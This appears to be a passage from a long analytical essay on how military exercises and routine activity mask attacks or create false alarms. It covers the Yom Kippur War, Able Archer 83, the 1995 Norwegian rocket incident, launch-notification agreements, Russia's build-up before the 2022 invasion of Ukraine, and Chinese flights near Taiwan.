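The Syrian front is the best evidence that the belief mattered more than conditioning. Aerial photographs showed 850 tanks deployed forward, up from 250 six months earlier, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from 2 in May. Even a crude anomaly detector would have raised an alarm. The Israelis had a usable baseline and saw the enormous difference, but Shalev attributed the build-up to Syrian fear of an Israeli attack, since Israel had shot down 13 Syrian aircraft in an air battle on 13 September.

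Deceivers usually build on a belief the target already holds, as they did in 110 of the 131 historical deception schemes (84%) counted in the US Army's deception manual. Tahrir 41 fits this pattern because it gave Israeli analysts a reason to keep an opinion they had formed long before.

Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, also chose not to activate certain highly sensitive systems for intercepting signals. Brookings says these might have provided more intelligence. A stronger claim would be hard to support, because so few Egyptians knew of the attack that the systems would have had to intercept senior commanders discussing it. Zeira's choice was a separate failure from conditioning, although he would presumably have chosen differently if he had expected war.

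### What historians dispute

Writers disagree about how to apportion the blame. In *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur 'intelligence failure'*, Rezk (2017) describes some who focus on individuals, particularly Zeira's handling of information, and others, mostly Egyptian, who stress the ingenuity of the deception. A third group emphasises how hard it is to pick out the signs of an attack from everything else. Rezk is most convinced by accounts that combine such general difficulties with Israel's dogmatic reliance on the concept.

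Marwan's loyalty is also disputed. If he was a double agent, Egypt may have planted the concept through him, in which case the fixed belief was itself a product of deception. Zeira came to think so, and many Egyptians regard Marwan as a national hero. Repeated Mossad reviews concluded that he was genuine, and Brookings reports that most experts agree. His conduct supports that conclusion, since he told Israel that Sadat had dropped the conditions the concept rested on, and his last warning allowed mobilisation to start before the attack.

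Rezk concludes from declassified documents and interviews that British and American analysts understood Sadat's intentions well, including his belief that a limited victory would serve his political aims, but underrated Egypt's army. If Israel made the same mistake, its analysts could have learned more from the exercises about what that army could do, even if the exercises concealed what it intended. Egyptian engineers had trained with powerful water pumps that could wash a gap through the Israeli sand rampart in about two hours. Israeli planners thought that breaking through and establishing a large bridgehead would take at least a day.

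The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) reports an account in which Israel's opening battles in Sinai might have gone just as badly, or worse, even with timely warning and full deployment. Historians who accept this account can still call the surprise an intelligence failure, but they cannot attribute all the early losses to it.

### Evidence the exercise did not explain

R. V. Jones, the wartime British scientific intelligence chief, argued that several independent kinds of sensor are much harder to deceive than one. For example, strips of foil can produce false echoes on a radar, but they will not look like aircraft in a photograph. The US Army's manual includes this point as a maxim, with the corollary that, within limits, the more channels a deceiver controls, the more likely the target is to believe the deception. In October 1973, photographs, radio traffic and newspaper reports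 could all support the same story, because most of the Egyptian army was carrying out what it believed was an exercise.

Other evidence came from people Egypt did not control, or from precautions an exercise did not require. Hussein had a source inside the Syrian army. The Soviet Union was evacuating families, and Israel intercepted a telephone call in which the Iraqi ambassador in Moscow explained that the Soviets expected an attack. Marwan worked out that war was a day away because Egypt's national airline moved its aircraft to Libya.

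In an invented example, an analyst starts with a 2% probability of war. Before Egypt began its exercises, a huge build-up at the canal would have been ten times as likely with war coming as without it, and a Soviet evacuation twenty times as likely. If the two signs are independent, together they raise the probability to 80%. After years of exercises, the build-up is about equally likely either way and adds nothing. The evacuation alone still raises the probability to 29%, which is ample reason to mobilise a reserve army that needs two days' notice.

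The real evacuation was more ambiguous, because Sadat had sent Soviet advisers home in 1972 and might have quarrelled with Moscow again. But a quarrel with Egypt would not easily explain a simultaneous evacuation from Syria.

Israel therefore had several independent sources, but only military intelligence assessed the evidence as a whole. The Mossad just collected it. The Americans could have checked this assessment, but they relied heavily on Israeli assessments themselves. Ray Cline, who headed intelligence at the US State Department, said afterwards that "we were brainwashed by the Israelis, who brainwashed themselves".

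The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure for the Israeli government, recommended that the Mossad and the foreign ministry build up their own analysis. Brookings doubts that this solved the problem. Before and during Israel's invasion of Lebanon in 1982, the Mossad grew too close to its Lebanese Christian allies, and military intelligence was reluctant to challenge it. Adding a second group of analysts helps prevent a shared mistake only if they are willing to disagree with the first.

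Different sensors can also provide different information. Early in the 1973 war, according to Brookings, Dayan put Israel's nuclear deterrent on alert and had its normally hidden Jericho missiles deployed where American satellites could see them. The Americans noticed this obvious departure from routine. But photographs of the launchers could not show what kind of warheads the missiles carried, and William Quandt, who was then at the White House, recalled that the Americans did not know.

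### False alerts before 224 battles

One war cannot show whether earlier false alerts generally help an attacker. A CIA research paper, *Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore*, tried to find out from data that the deception scholar Barton Whaley had collected on battles between 1914 and 1973. Each cell in the table gives the number of cases in which the attacker achieved surprise:

| | After earlier false alerts | Without earlier false alerts |
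|---|---|---|
| All cases | 24 of 26 (92%) | 132 of 198 (67%) |
| Attacker used deception | 23 of 23 (100%) | 106 of 115 (92%) |
| Attacker did not use deception | 1 of 3 (33%) | 26 of 83 (31%) |

The gap of 26 percentage points in the top row is weaker evidence for crying wolf than it appears, because most of it disappears after accounting for deception. Attackers used deception in 88% of the cases with false alerts and 58% of the others, and surprise was more common when they used deception, whether or not there had been false alerts. If the 26 false-alert cases had the same surprise rates as cases without false alerts but with the same use of deception, about 22 would have ended in surprise instead of 24, a difference of 7 percentage points.

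Even that 7-point difference may be due to chance. All nine cases in which deception failed to produce surprise were cases without false alerts, but a split like that would occur about 18% of the time even if false alerts made no difference. The data also don't rule out a real benefit from false alerts. Deception already goes with surprise 92% of the time, which leaves little room for improvement, and three cases without deception are too few to show anything.

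The paper also found that attackers had rarely planned the false alerts, so most of the 26 cases resemble Hitler's postponements more than a deliberate campaign. The cases can suggest how defenders respond to false alerts, but they provide very little evidence about whether an attacker can produce that response on purpose.

The US Army's manual does describe one British ruse that relied on routine. Mosquito bombers had repeatedly flown the same route to bomb Berlin. On 17 August 1943, eight of them flew it again and drew 203 German fighters to the city, while 597 other bombers set out for the rocket research site at Peenemünde. The British lost 40 of the 597. The earlier raids on Berlin were real, so the Germans had learned to expect Mosquitoes there rather than to ignore an alarm.

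The CIA paper warned readers about its sample, and there are good reasons for caution. Attackers achieved surprise in 70% of Whaley's cases, which probably reflects his interest in surprise more than how often it occurs in battle. Historians also have more reason to look for earlier false alerts when a defender was surprised than when it was ready. A list of battles also leaves out every false alert that wasn't followed by a battle, including any that led the defender to prepare so well that the attacker gave up.

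The Army manual later made the evidence look much stronger than it was. It says that attackers achieved surprise 92% of the time when they combined false alerts with other deception, and only 67% of the time when they used deception without false alerts. But those figures compare all cases with false alerts to all cases without them, whether or not the attacker used deception. When attackers did use deception, they achieved surprise 100% of the time with false alerts and 92% of the time without them. The manual contradicts its own 92% figure by also saying that false alerts together with deception produced surprise in all 23 cases. A planner who trusted the manual's main comparison would think that false alerts added 25 percentage points to a deception's chance of success, when the data show 8 at most.

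### When to spend a surprise

Israeli analysts expected the exercise of October 1973 to end like the earlier ones. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) explains why such a record can mislead. A government may have a means of surprise, such as a double agent, a cracked code or a sudden change in its standard procedures. Using it usually reveals it, so the government has to decide which occasion justifies using it.

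Axelrod shows that the best policy in his model is to wait until the stakes reach a threshold and then act. A die game reproduces his figures, with the number rolled representing the stakes. A player who uses the surprise collects twice that number in dollars, and the game ends. A player who waits pays that number in dollars and rolls again.

Suppose the player acts on a roll of 3 or higher. The average roll on which the player acts is 4.5, which pays $9. The player first waits an average of 0.5 times, and each wait costs an average of $1.50, so waiting costs $0.75 on average. The policy is therefore worth $8.25, more than any other threshold.

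In world politics a few events matter far more than the rest. Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict*, represent this by giving the six faces of the die stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The last column applies those stakes to the same game:

| Act on this roll or higher | Value with stakes of 1 to 6 | Value with stakes of 1 to 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.00 | $21.00 |
| 2 | $7.80 | $24.60 |
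| 3 | $8.25 | $29.25 |
| 4 | $8.00 | $35.00 |
| 5 | $6.00 | $40.50 |
| 6 | –$3.00 | $33.00 |

With the more unequal stakes, the player should let four of the six numbers pass and wait for a 5.

Axelrod and Iliev's own model has no charge for waiting. Instead, the means of surprise may stop working. Its value for a given threshold is

*V* = *pG* / [(1 − *wP*) + *pw*(*P* − *S*)].

Here *p* is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given period, *G* is the average gain when they do, and *w* discounts later gains. *P* is the chance that the means of surprise survives a period in which its owner doesn't use it, and *S* is the chance that it survives being used. The owner picks the threshold that makes *V* largest. Waiting for high stakes is worthwhile when *P* is high, *S* is low and the largest stakes are rare.

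A reputation for harmless exercises meets all three conditions. Each uneventful exercise preserves the reputation and may strengthen it, while a single attack destroys it. A state would sacrifice it for a major war, which is rare and enormously important.

A patient deceiver behaves exactly like a state with nothing to hide until the stakes reach the threshold. Its record at low stakes is therefore poor evidence of what it will do at high stakes, and more of the same evidence doesn't help. An anomaly detector trained on ten years of quiet has this problem, because its data cover only how the adversary behaves when it does not want a war. Axelrod infers that leaders may be most overconfident in their predictions just when the stakes become large. He also suggests that better observation technology may increase the potential for surprise.

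This applies especially to nuclear forces, but it doesn't mean that every routine exercise conceals a plan. The model describes what a rational deceiver would do and doesn't estimate how many states are deceivers.

In the model, the stakes are also outside a government's control, like a roll of the die. Sadat, however, chose the date of his war and could prepare the surprise to fit it. Axelrod also notes an exception to the case for patience. If a means of surprise is likely to leak as the years pass, a long peace makes waiting riskier, and its owner has reason to use it early for smaller gains, such as influencing which weapons a rival buys.

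## Nuclear exercises and test launches: Able Archer 83 and advance notice

In 1973, Israeli analysts believed that preparations for an attack were an exercise. Part of the Soviet military may have made the opposite mistake in November 1983, when NATO held Able Archer 83, its annual rehearsal of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on alert. NATO had changed the exercise since the year before, and changes to a routine may alarm observers who know it well.

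The Soviet Union was then developing RYaN (from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack"), a way to detect preparations for a Western nuclear attack. As part of this work, the KGB both ran a computer model that compared the strength of the two superpowers and drew up a list of warning signs for intelligence officers to look for.

### Scoring the balance and counting the signs

Most public information about the computer model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a secret 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which the US government partly declassified in 2015. The KGB began using the model in 1979, and about 200 employees supplied it with data. It held some 40,000 weighted items, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War.

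The model set American power at 100 and rated Soviet power on the same scale. Its experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at a score of 60, and preferred a margin of 70. By 1984, the score had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security.

The model measured the balance of power rather than detecting anomalies, on the assumption that the United States might attack if it got far enough ahead. A low score was a reason to fear an attack some day, but not evidence that anyone was preparing one. The board found no sign that the Soviet military had tied the model to its war plans.

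The list of warning signs worked more like an anomaly detector. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) told officers to look for former presidents arriving in Washington, officials suddenly leaving dinners at the same time, and many official cars parked at the White House. VanHerck's command automated a similar count of parked cars almost 40 years later. The military signs included submarines leaving port in a hurry and aircraft appearing at bases where nobody had seen them before.

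Many of these signs are informative only when compared with a baseline. The *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986), by East Germany's security ministry, the Stasi, called it a "proven axiom" that analysts could judge unusual events only against a normal situation they had monitored continuously. The Stasi was then covering 226 of the 292 signs on the list, some only partly, and had no reliable way to check on American strategic nuclear forces.

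In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, Fischer finds no evidence that either service ranked the signs, weighted them or decided how many would mean an attack. If each of the 226 signs had an independent 1% chance of appearing in a harmless month, at least one would appear in about 90% of harmless months, so analysts would have to wait for several at once.

But a large exercise produces many of the signs of a sudden attack at once. In the KGB's monthly report *About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators* (1987), Soviet analysts wrote that the American exercise Proud Scout had touched on "basically all aspects" of these signs. They expressed no alarm and expected NATO activity to fall in December, after the annual exercises ended. By then, they considered American rehearsals for nuclear war normal for November. Relations had also improved, so repetition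 may not be the only reason they were calm.

The list treated exercises inconsistently. One sign was unusual activity at NATO headquarters outside large exercises, so anything an attacker hid inside an exercise would not count. Another was units kept at high readiness on the pretext of an exercise. The Stasi later suggested adding cases where Western intelligence services kept to their usual routine when events should have made them busier. It also wanted to count both increases and decreases in some kinds of cross-border travel. The list included so many possibilities that almost anything could look like a warning.

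At least one KGB general, Lev Shapkin, saw the problem. Wolf (1984), the head of East German foreign intelligence, recorded Shapkin's warning against being deceived by the large number of Western measures in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*. About a third of Western nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a surprise attack might need few visible preparations. Shapkin wanted to limit the list to steps an attacker could not skip, and to focus on discovering the political decision to attack. That would have made the system harder to fool, because an adversary can rehearse almost everything except a real decision. It would also have required agents close to Western leaders, and Fischer infers that neither service had them.

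### Reports written to order

In February 1983, the KGB ordered its stations in London and other NATO capitals to report on preparations for a nuclear attack every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the London officers working on these reports did not believe an attack was near, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was wrong. But the station had sent alarming reports on Western military preparations to satisfy Moscow's demands.

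Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, described a "vicious circle" in which Moscow asked for alarming information, was alarmed by what it received, and asked for more.

This can happen without anyone lying. An officer ordered to look for officials working late will find some. If officials are as likely to work late in peacetime as before an attack, a report of it is not evidence either way. But headquarters may treat a growing number of such reports as growing evidence of danger, when the number has grown only because headquarters asked for them. Regular reports that nothing had changed could have helped Moscow establish a baseline, but only if officers had felt free to send them.

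This probably had less influence in 1983 than many accounts suggest. Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that RYaN was still a research project at the time. A month before Able Archer, the KGB's foreign intelligence chief told the Stasi that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". The KGB did not set up a division to run the project until July 1984, and the list of 292 signs was not final until 1986. RYaN's computers are therefore unlikely to have raised an alarm in November 1983, although KGB officers in London had been collecting information for it for months.

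### A familiar exercise with new features

Able Archer was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters staff practise making decisions and sending messages while few troops move. It came at the end of Autumn Forge, a much larger series of NATO exercises. Soviet intelligence monitored it every year, and the Soviets usually responded by collecting more intelligence and raising readiness at some garrisons.

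NATO made two main changes to the exercise in 1983. It tested new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, with more emphasis on messages from headquarters to lower units. It also started the imaginary forces at normal readiness and moved them through each stage of alert by message, whereas in earlier years they had been on general alert throughout. This gradual build-up made the exercise look more like a real move towards war.

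Schaefer and colleagues mention other features of the exercises that matched signs on the KGB's list. During Autumn Forge, the United States flew 16,000 troops to Europe under radio silence. In Able Archer itself, participants put on protective gear and moved to an alternative war headquarters.

But new features are weak evidence of an attack, because armies use exercises to try out new things. Miles notes that the 1981 exercises had also introduced new communications technology, and Warsaw Pact observers stayed calm. Analysts who compare each exercise only with the last one will find something unusual almost every year. If they allow for a normal amount of change, they will raise fewer false alarms, but an adversary could then gradually make its exercises more like an attack.

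The Soviet reaction in 1983 was much stronger than usual. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board counted more than 36 Soviet intelligence flights, significantly more than during earlier Able Archers. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. From 4 to 10 November, the air forces suspended all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible available for combat. Some units were at 30 minutes' readiness around the clock.

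Soviet commanders had particular reason to suspect that a NATO exercise could turn into an attack. In their own war games, NATO always launched its attack from a large training exercise, and in 1968 the Soviet Union had used exercises as cover for sending troops into Czechoslovakia.

Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, saw the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness. The board later wrote that the officers in charge had "acted correctly out of instinct, not informed guidance". If they had raised their own alert, Soviet intelligence could have detected real preparations as well as simulated ones. The Soviet alert seems to have ended by 11 November, the last day of the exercise.

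### Was there a real war scare?

The board concluded that important Soviet leaders genuinely feared an American first strike. It was more cautious about Able Archer itself, writing that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" that the exercise was cover for an attack, but that the depth of their concern was hard to gauge.

The board also criticised two American intelligence estimates from 1984, which had dismissed Soviet talk of imminent war as propaganda. A CIA study explains that the reports of a Soviet intelligence alert came mainly from British intelligence and were fragmentary. The British also protected the identity of their source, Gordievsky, so the Americans could not independently check his reliability.

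In his CIA study *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), Fischer concluded that the war scare was real. Miles points out, however, that Fischer relied on Gordievsky's published account for Moscow's response to Able Archer, and that he acknowledged senior Soviet officials had said the exercise never came to the top leaders' attention. After reading the Stasi files, Fischer took a milder view and described the Soviets as "nervous but not to the point of shaking in their boots".

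Miles found no evidence in the available Warsaw Pact documents that leaders thought the exercise might hide an attack, or that they considered striking first. He adds that historians who make the most use of Eastern European archives tend to be the most sceptical of the war scare. Russian memoirs usually treat the shooting down of a Korean airliner in September 1983 as the most dangerous moment of the period and do not mention Able Archer. Andropov, then head of the KGB, told the Stasi's chief in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one.

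The National Security Archive (2018), an American research organisation, published Soviet documents showing that concern about the risk of war reached the Politburo and the General Staff in the autumn of 1983. This supports the idea that the leadership was frightened, but fearing war in general is different from believing that one particular exercise was the start of it.

The strongest evidence on each side is compatible. Some air units took unusual precautions, and there is little sign that the leaders expected an attack. Miles's argument about RYaN does not explain the helicopters carrying nuclear weapons, but commanders could have ordered those flights after hearing about the exercise from ordinary military intelligence. They could have done so without thinking an attack likely, since even a small chance of a disastrous attack can justify preparing for it, as in Grabo's Pearl Harbor example.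 Most Soviet military and KGB files remain closed, so new evidence could change this account.

Misreadings like these were common. Blackwell (2020), in *Cognitive Hyper-Dissonance*, counted 208 American and Soviet land-based nuclear exercises during the Cold War and found that each side misjudged the other's capabilities and intentions. Soviet planners expected a war in Europe to turn nuclear quickly because NATO's exercises regularly did. The Soviets used nuclear weapons first in almost all of their own exercises, yet some American analysts persuaded themselves that the Soviets would not do so in a real war. Exercises therefore affected expectations about how an adversary would fight, as well as about what it normally did in peacetime.

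### What makes a test launch look different

Test launches can also be part of a baseline. The KGB's list of warning signs included an American decision to stop scheduled test launches and prepare combat missiles at the test sites instead. Because testing was routine, a sudden pause could be a warning.

When a missile does fly, warning crews have several ways to tell a test from an attack:

| Feature | Usual test | Large nuclear attack | Could repetition blur the difference? |
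|---|---|---|---|
| Number | One missile or a few | Dozens to thousands | Only for small attacks |
| Direction | Towards a test range or open ocean | Towards the target country | Hardly at all |
| Place | A known test site or sea area | Many bases and submarines | Partly |
| Closure areas | Ships and aircraft receive warnings to stay away | None needed | Yes |

A missile's direction is the hardest feature to disguise. American test missiles usually fly from California to Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, and many Russian ones land in Kamchatka in the far east of Russia. To make the flight path of a real attack seem routine, a state would have to keep firing missiles towards its enemy, which could itself start a war. But satellites need time to establish a missile's direction, and radars may not detect the missile until later. Crews familiar with a launch site could be less worried during those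 first minutes.

The number of missiles launched offers almost as much protection. Even a large group of launches can be a test, as in 1991, when a Soviet submarine fired 16 missiles in one salvo. A state that often held such tests might make a small attack harder to recognise by number alone, but it would use up expensive missiles, and the tests would still be far smaller than a full attack.

A state can make closure areas routine much more easily, by announcing them often, making them large, and postponing or cancelling the launches. After a while, a watcher learns little from another announcement. Still, closing the sea near Kamchatka would not explain a missile flying towards Washington.

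### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews saw something that resembled a missile from an American submarine. Such a missile could have opened an attack by setting off a nuclear explosion high above Russian radars to blind them. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The rocket came down near Spitsbergen, well away from Russia. Specialists disagree about how close Russia came to a decision to launch.

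Rockets had been launched from Andøya for decades, but this one was larger and flew much higher. As with Able Archer, a change in a familiar activity made it look threatening. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks in advance, but the message did not reach the radar crews.

In 2000, the United States and Russia agreed to build a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share data from their warning systems, but it never opened. If it had worked as planned, each side could have checked an announced launch against the other's data as well as its own.

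### The notification agreements still in force

Governments have several agreements to warn one another about launches and exercises:

| Agreement | What it covers | Notice required |
|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet launch agreement, 1988 | Launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | At least 24 hours |
| US-Soviet exercise agreement, 1989 | One major strategic exercise with heavy bombers each year | At least 14 days |
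| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Ballistic missiles and space rockets | No fixed period |
| Vienna Document, 2011 version | Large military exercises, mainly in Europe | At least 42 days, with exceptions |

Under the 1988 agreement, each notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads should land. The two governments send these notices through dedicated centres. Russia took on the Soviet Union's obligations.

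New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, but the 1988 agreement is separate and, like the 1989 agreement, has no end date. Either side can leave the 1988 agreement with 12 months' written notice, so a withdrawal announced on the day New START expired would not take effect until February 2027. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would continue to send launch notices.

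The end of New START did remove other information. The treaty had required both sides to exchange data on their missiles and bombers, report changes, and allow inspections to check the data. Inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the data exchanges broke down in 2023. Each country must now rely more on what it can observe from outside.

The Hague Code covers more countries, with over 140 members, but it is voluntary and China has not joined. China has a launch notification agreement with Russia but no comparable permanent one with the United States. It did give Washington some notice before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

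The Vienna Document is a political commitment among members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which includes Russia and the United States. It requires advance notice of exercises with at least 9,000 troops, among other thresholds, and invitations to foreign observers for exercises with at least 13,000. A command-post exercise such as Able Archer could therefore fall outside these requirements, even if its messages were alarming.

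Another exception lets a government wait to announce a drill until it begins if the drill is a surprise to the troops taking part. The government need not invite observers unless the drill lasts more than 72 hours. Armies have good reason to test readiness without warning, but the exception also lets a government assemble a large force before it has to explain why. Russia held many such drills in the years before its full invasion of Ukraine. The document has not expired, but Russia has largely stopped carrying it out.

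### Honest notice and false notice

Advance notice helps an honest state because it explains alarming activity to the other side before it begins. Suppose 99% of real tests come with notice, while only 10% of attackers would send a false notice. Notice is then about ten times as likely before a test as before an attack, so it gives the other side useful reassurance.

On the same figures, a launch without notice is much more frightening. Only 1% of tests would lack notice, compared with 90% of attacks, so a missing notice is 90 times as likely with an attack as with a test. The better a notification system works, the more dangerous a lost message becomes. After 1995, the obvious remedy was to make sure radar crews received the notice and knew whom to call if they did not.

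If every attacker sent a false notice, notices would provide almost no reassurance. A false notice of a missile launch would probably work for only a few minutes, because it includes where the missile should land and radar tracking can soon show whether the missile is heading there. A false notice of an exercise can work for much longer, as it did for Egypt in 1973.

Watchers can still compare an exercise with its notice. If the notice includes the number of troops, the locations and the end date, they can see when an army brings more soldiers than announced or fails to leave on time. Observers on the ground may also notice field hospitals, live ammunition or other preparations that don't fit the exercise. But an attacker can strike before the announced end date, as Egypt did, and a long record of truthful notices would make a false one more convincing.

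Advance notice can be useful even before a real attack. In November 2024, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, with non-nuclear warheads at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Pentagon said Russia had notified the United States shortly before the launch through the channel for reducing nuclear risks. Russia had good reason to send an accurate warning, because it wanted to hit Ukraine without making the Americans think they were under nuclear attack.

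## Build-ups described as exercises: Russia in 2021 and 2022, and China around Taiwan

In spring 2021, Russia massed troops near Ukraine, called the deployment a readiness check, and then withdrew most of them. The following winter it massed a much larger force, describing part of the deployment as an exercise in Belarus, and on 24 February 2022 it invaded. China has flown thousands of military aircraft towards Taiwan since 2020 and held half a dozen large exercises around the island, but it has not attacked. The Russian case can help identify the evidence that separated an invasion from an exercise, because its outcome is known. The Chinese case is unresolved, but Taiwan's daily aircraft counts can be used to measure how far a baseline has moved.

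### From a surprise check to an invasion

Russia described its deployment of April 2021 as a surprise check of its southern and western forces, a kind of drill that the Vienna Document exempts from advance notice. Ukrainian sources put the force at up to 80,000 troops (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024, *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*). Most of the soldiers later returned to their bases. According to The Intercept (2022), American intelligence noticed that some troops and equipment stayed near the border, which would make the next mobilisation quicker. Egypt had gained the same advantage in 1973 by leaving bridging equipment at the Suez Canal.

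In September, Russia and Belarus held Zapad-21, one of a series of exercises that rotates among Russia's military districts. Some of the most important units and large stocks of ammunition then stayed in Belarus. By December, American officials believed that Russia had 70,000 troops in position and could bring the total to 175,000.

*Russia moves more troops westward amid Ukraine tensions* (Isachenkov, 2022) reported that in January 2022 Russia announced joint drills in Belarus and sent troops from its far east to take part. The drills were due to end on 20 February, but that day Belarus announced that the Russians would stay. Four days later, Russian forces crossed from Belarus into Ukraine. The Washington Post's *Nine ways Russia botched its invasion of Ukraine* reports that some captured soldiers thought they had been sent on an exercise. As in Egypt, eavesdropping on such soldiers would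 have revealed little.

The earlier build-ups did not raise the baseline enough to hide the invasion force from a detector trained on the previous year's troop numbers. In early 2022, Estonia's foreign intelligence service estimated that Russia had more than 150,000 troops near Ukraine, nearly twice the April 2021 figure.

Russia's own announcements could have distorted a baseline more. Russia suggested that up to 200,000 troops took part in Zapad-21, a figure that Gustafson and colleagues call grossly inflated. Analysts who entered that number in their baseline would have found the invasion force smaller than a routine exercise. Exaggerating the size of an exercise takes almost no effort, so analysts should base their baselines on the troops that sensors detect rather than on announced figures.

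### Why Western governments disagreed

Western governments saw much the same build-up but disagreed about what Putin would do with it. French military intelligence had a "clear and comprehensive" understanding of the deployment, according to the general who later led the service. But the French thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. They also expected Russia to delay any attack until the weather improved. Bruno Kahl, head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, said in late January that Russia was prepared to attack but had not yet decided to.

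Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also doubted that Putin would invade. Ukrainian planners expected any main attack to come in Donbas, where fighting had gone on since 2014, and thought the troops north of Kyiv were a diversion.

The Americans and British had evidence about the plan itself. In the BBC's *Ukraine*, a Western intelligence official says that from the summer of 2021 they saw a small group of senior Russians planning to invade the whole country. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which weighs evidence from all the agencies, judged late that year that an invasion was "highly likely". Some allies remained unconvinced because the Americans and British would not reveal their sources and had been wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

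The repeated build-ups explain little of this disagreement. The doubters mostly argued that an invasion would be irrational, not that earlier build-ups had ended peacefully. The spring withdrawal may have made it easier to believe that Russia was bluffing, but there is little direct evidence that it did. Gustafson and colleagues attribute the French error to mirror imaging, which means assuming that an adversary weighs potential losses as you do. The French correctly expected that a war would do Russia great harm, but they overestimated how much this would deter Putin.

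American and British officials also raised false alarms. They thought an invasion was likely on 20 January, and President Biden told allies it could come on 16 February. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* describes a worry that repeated public warnings would damage the agencies' credibility. The dates may have been wrong because Putin had not yet decided to invade. Senior American officials told The Intercept that he did not make a final decision until shortly before the attack, although they would not say how they knew.

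Estonia's intelligence service avoided this problem by forecasting that Russia would be ready for a full-scale attack from the second half of February, after which only a political decision would be needed. Analysts can observe readiness much more easily than one man's decision. But such a warning may leave very little time, because once troops are in position, commanders can order an attack with only hours' notice.

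### Signs that an exercise does not need

In late January 2022, three US officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood and other medical supplies towards Ukraine (*Russia moves blood supplies near Ukraine, adding to U.S. concern, officials say*, 2022). An army on exercise needs to treat some injuries, but not mass casualties. Blood is also hard to keep at the front permanently, because refrigerated red cells last only about six weeks. Russia would have had to replace the stock about nine times a year, though it could have reduced waste by passing unused blood to civilian hospitals.

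Such evidence can also be hard to confirm, because satellites can photograph a field hospital but not the contents of its refrigerators. According to Euromaidan Press' *Reports about Russian blood supplies on Ukraine border may be psyops*, Ukraine's defence ministry said the story about blood supplies had come from anonymous officials and might be part of Russia's psychological warfare.

Other signs came from budgets and logistics. Hot Air's *U.S. struggled to convince allies and Zelensky of risk of Ukraine invasion* (2022) quotes a Washington Post report in which Avril Haines, then the US director of national intelligence, described "unusual and sharp increases in funding" for military contingency operations and building up reserves. Satellite images also showed the arrival of support units Russia would need to sustain an invasion.

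These preparations could also have been part of an expensive bluff, since sending blood supplies would make a threat more believable. Pentagon analysts thought the deployment was much larger and costlier than a bluff required. Their argument was reasonable, but it depended on how much they thought Putin would spend to extract concessions.

Secret plans and orders were stronger evidence, because a bluff relies on what the other side can see. Shortly before the invasion, American intelligence reported that Russian commanders had received orders to proceed. Former officials told The Intercept that the United States had probably intercepted communications within the Russian government and armed forces, which involved more people as Putin's orders passed down the chain of command. Only preparations for a real invasion require such messages. A state that knew which channels its adversary was reading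 could still send false orders through them.

Software may also have detected the danger. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite the company Rhombus Power, whose software reportedly predicted the invasion, but that prediction is hard to judge without a public record of the software's false alarms. One would at least want to know what it predicted in April 2021. If it forecast an invasion then too, its record for the year would be one hit and one false alarm, which a simple count of troops could have matched.

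### Counting Chinese aircraft

Taiwan's defence ministry has published regular reports on Chinese military flights since September 2020 (Lewis, 2023, *2022 in ADIZ Violations*). The reports first covered aircraft entering Taiwan's air defence identification zone (ADIZ), a large area beyond its territorial airspace where it monitors approaching aircraft. More recent totals often include every Chinese military aircraft that Taiwan detects nearby.

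| Year | Aircraft entering the ADIZ | All aircraft detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 380 | No comparable figure |
| 2021 | 972 | No comparable figure |
| 2022 | 1,738 | No comparable figure |
| 2023 | 1,703 | 4,734 |
| 2024 | 3,070 to 3,615 | 5,107 |
| 2025 | No reliable figure | 5,400 to 5,709 |
| January to November 2026 | No reliable figure | 2,558 |

The figure for 2020 and most of those in the last column come from a report by Taiwan's ruling party, published in the Taipei Times (2026). The ADIZ counts from 2021 onwards come from *China's military coercion of Taiwan*, by the Australian research institute ASPI. The lower figure for 2024 comes from the Jamestown Foundation's *Military Implications of PLA Aircraft Incursions in Taiwan's Airspace 2024*. The total for 2026 is the sum of the monthly counts in Connell (2026), *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update*.

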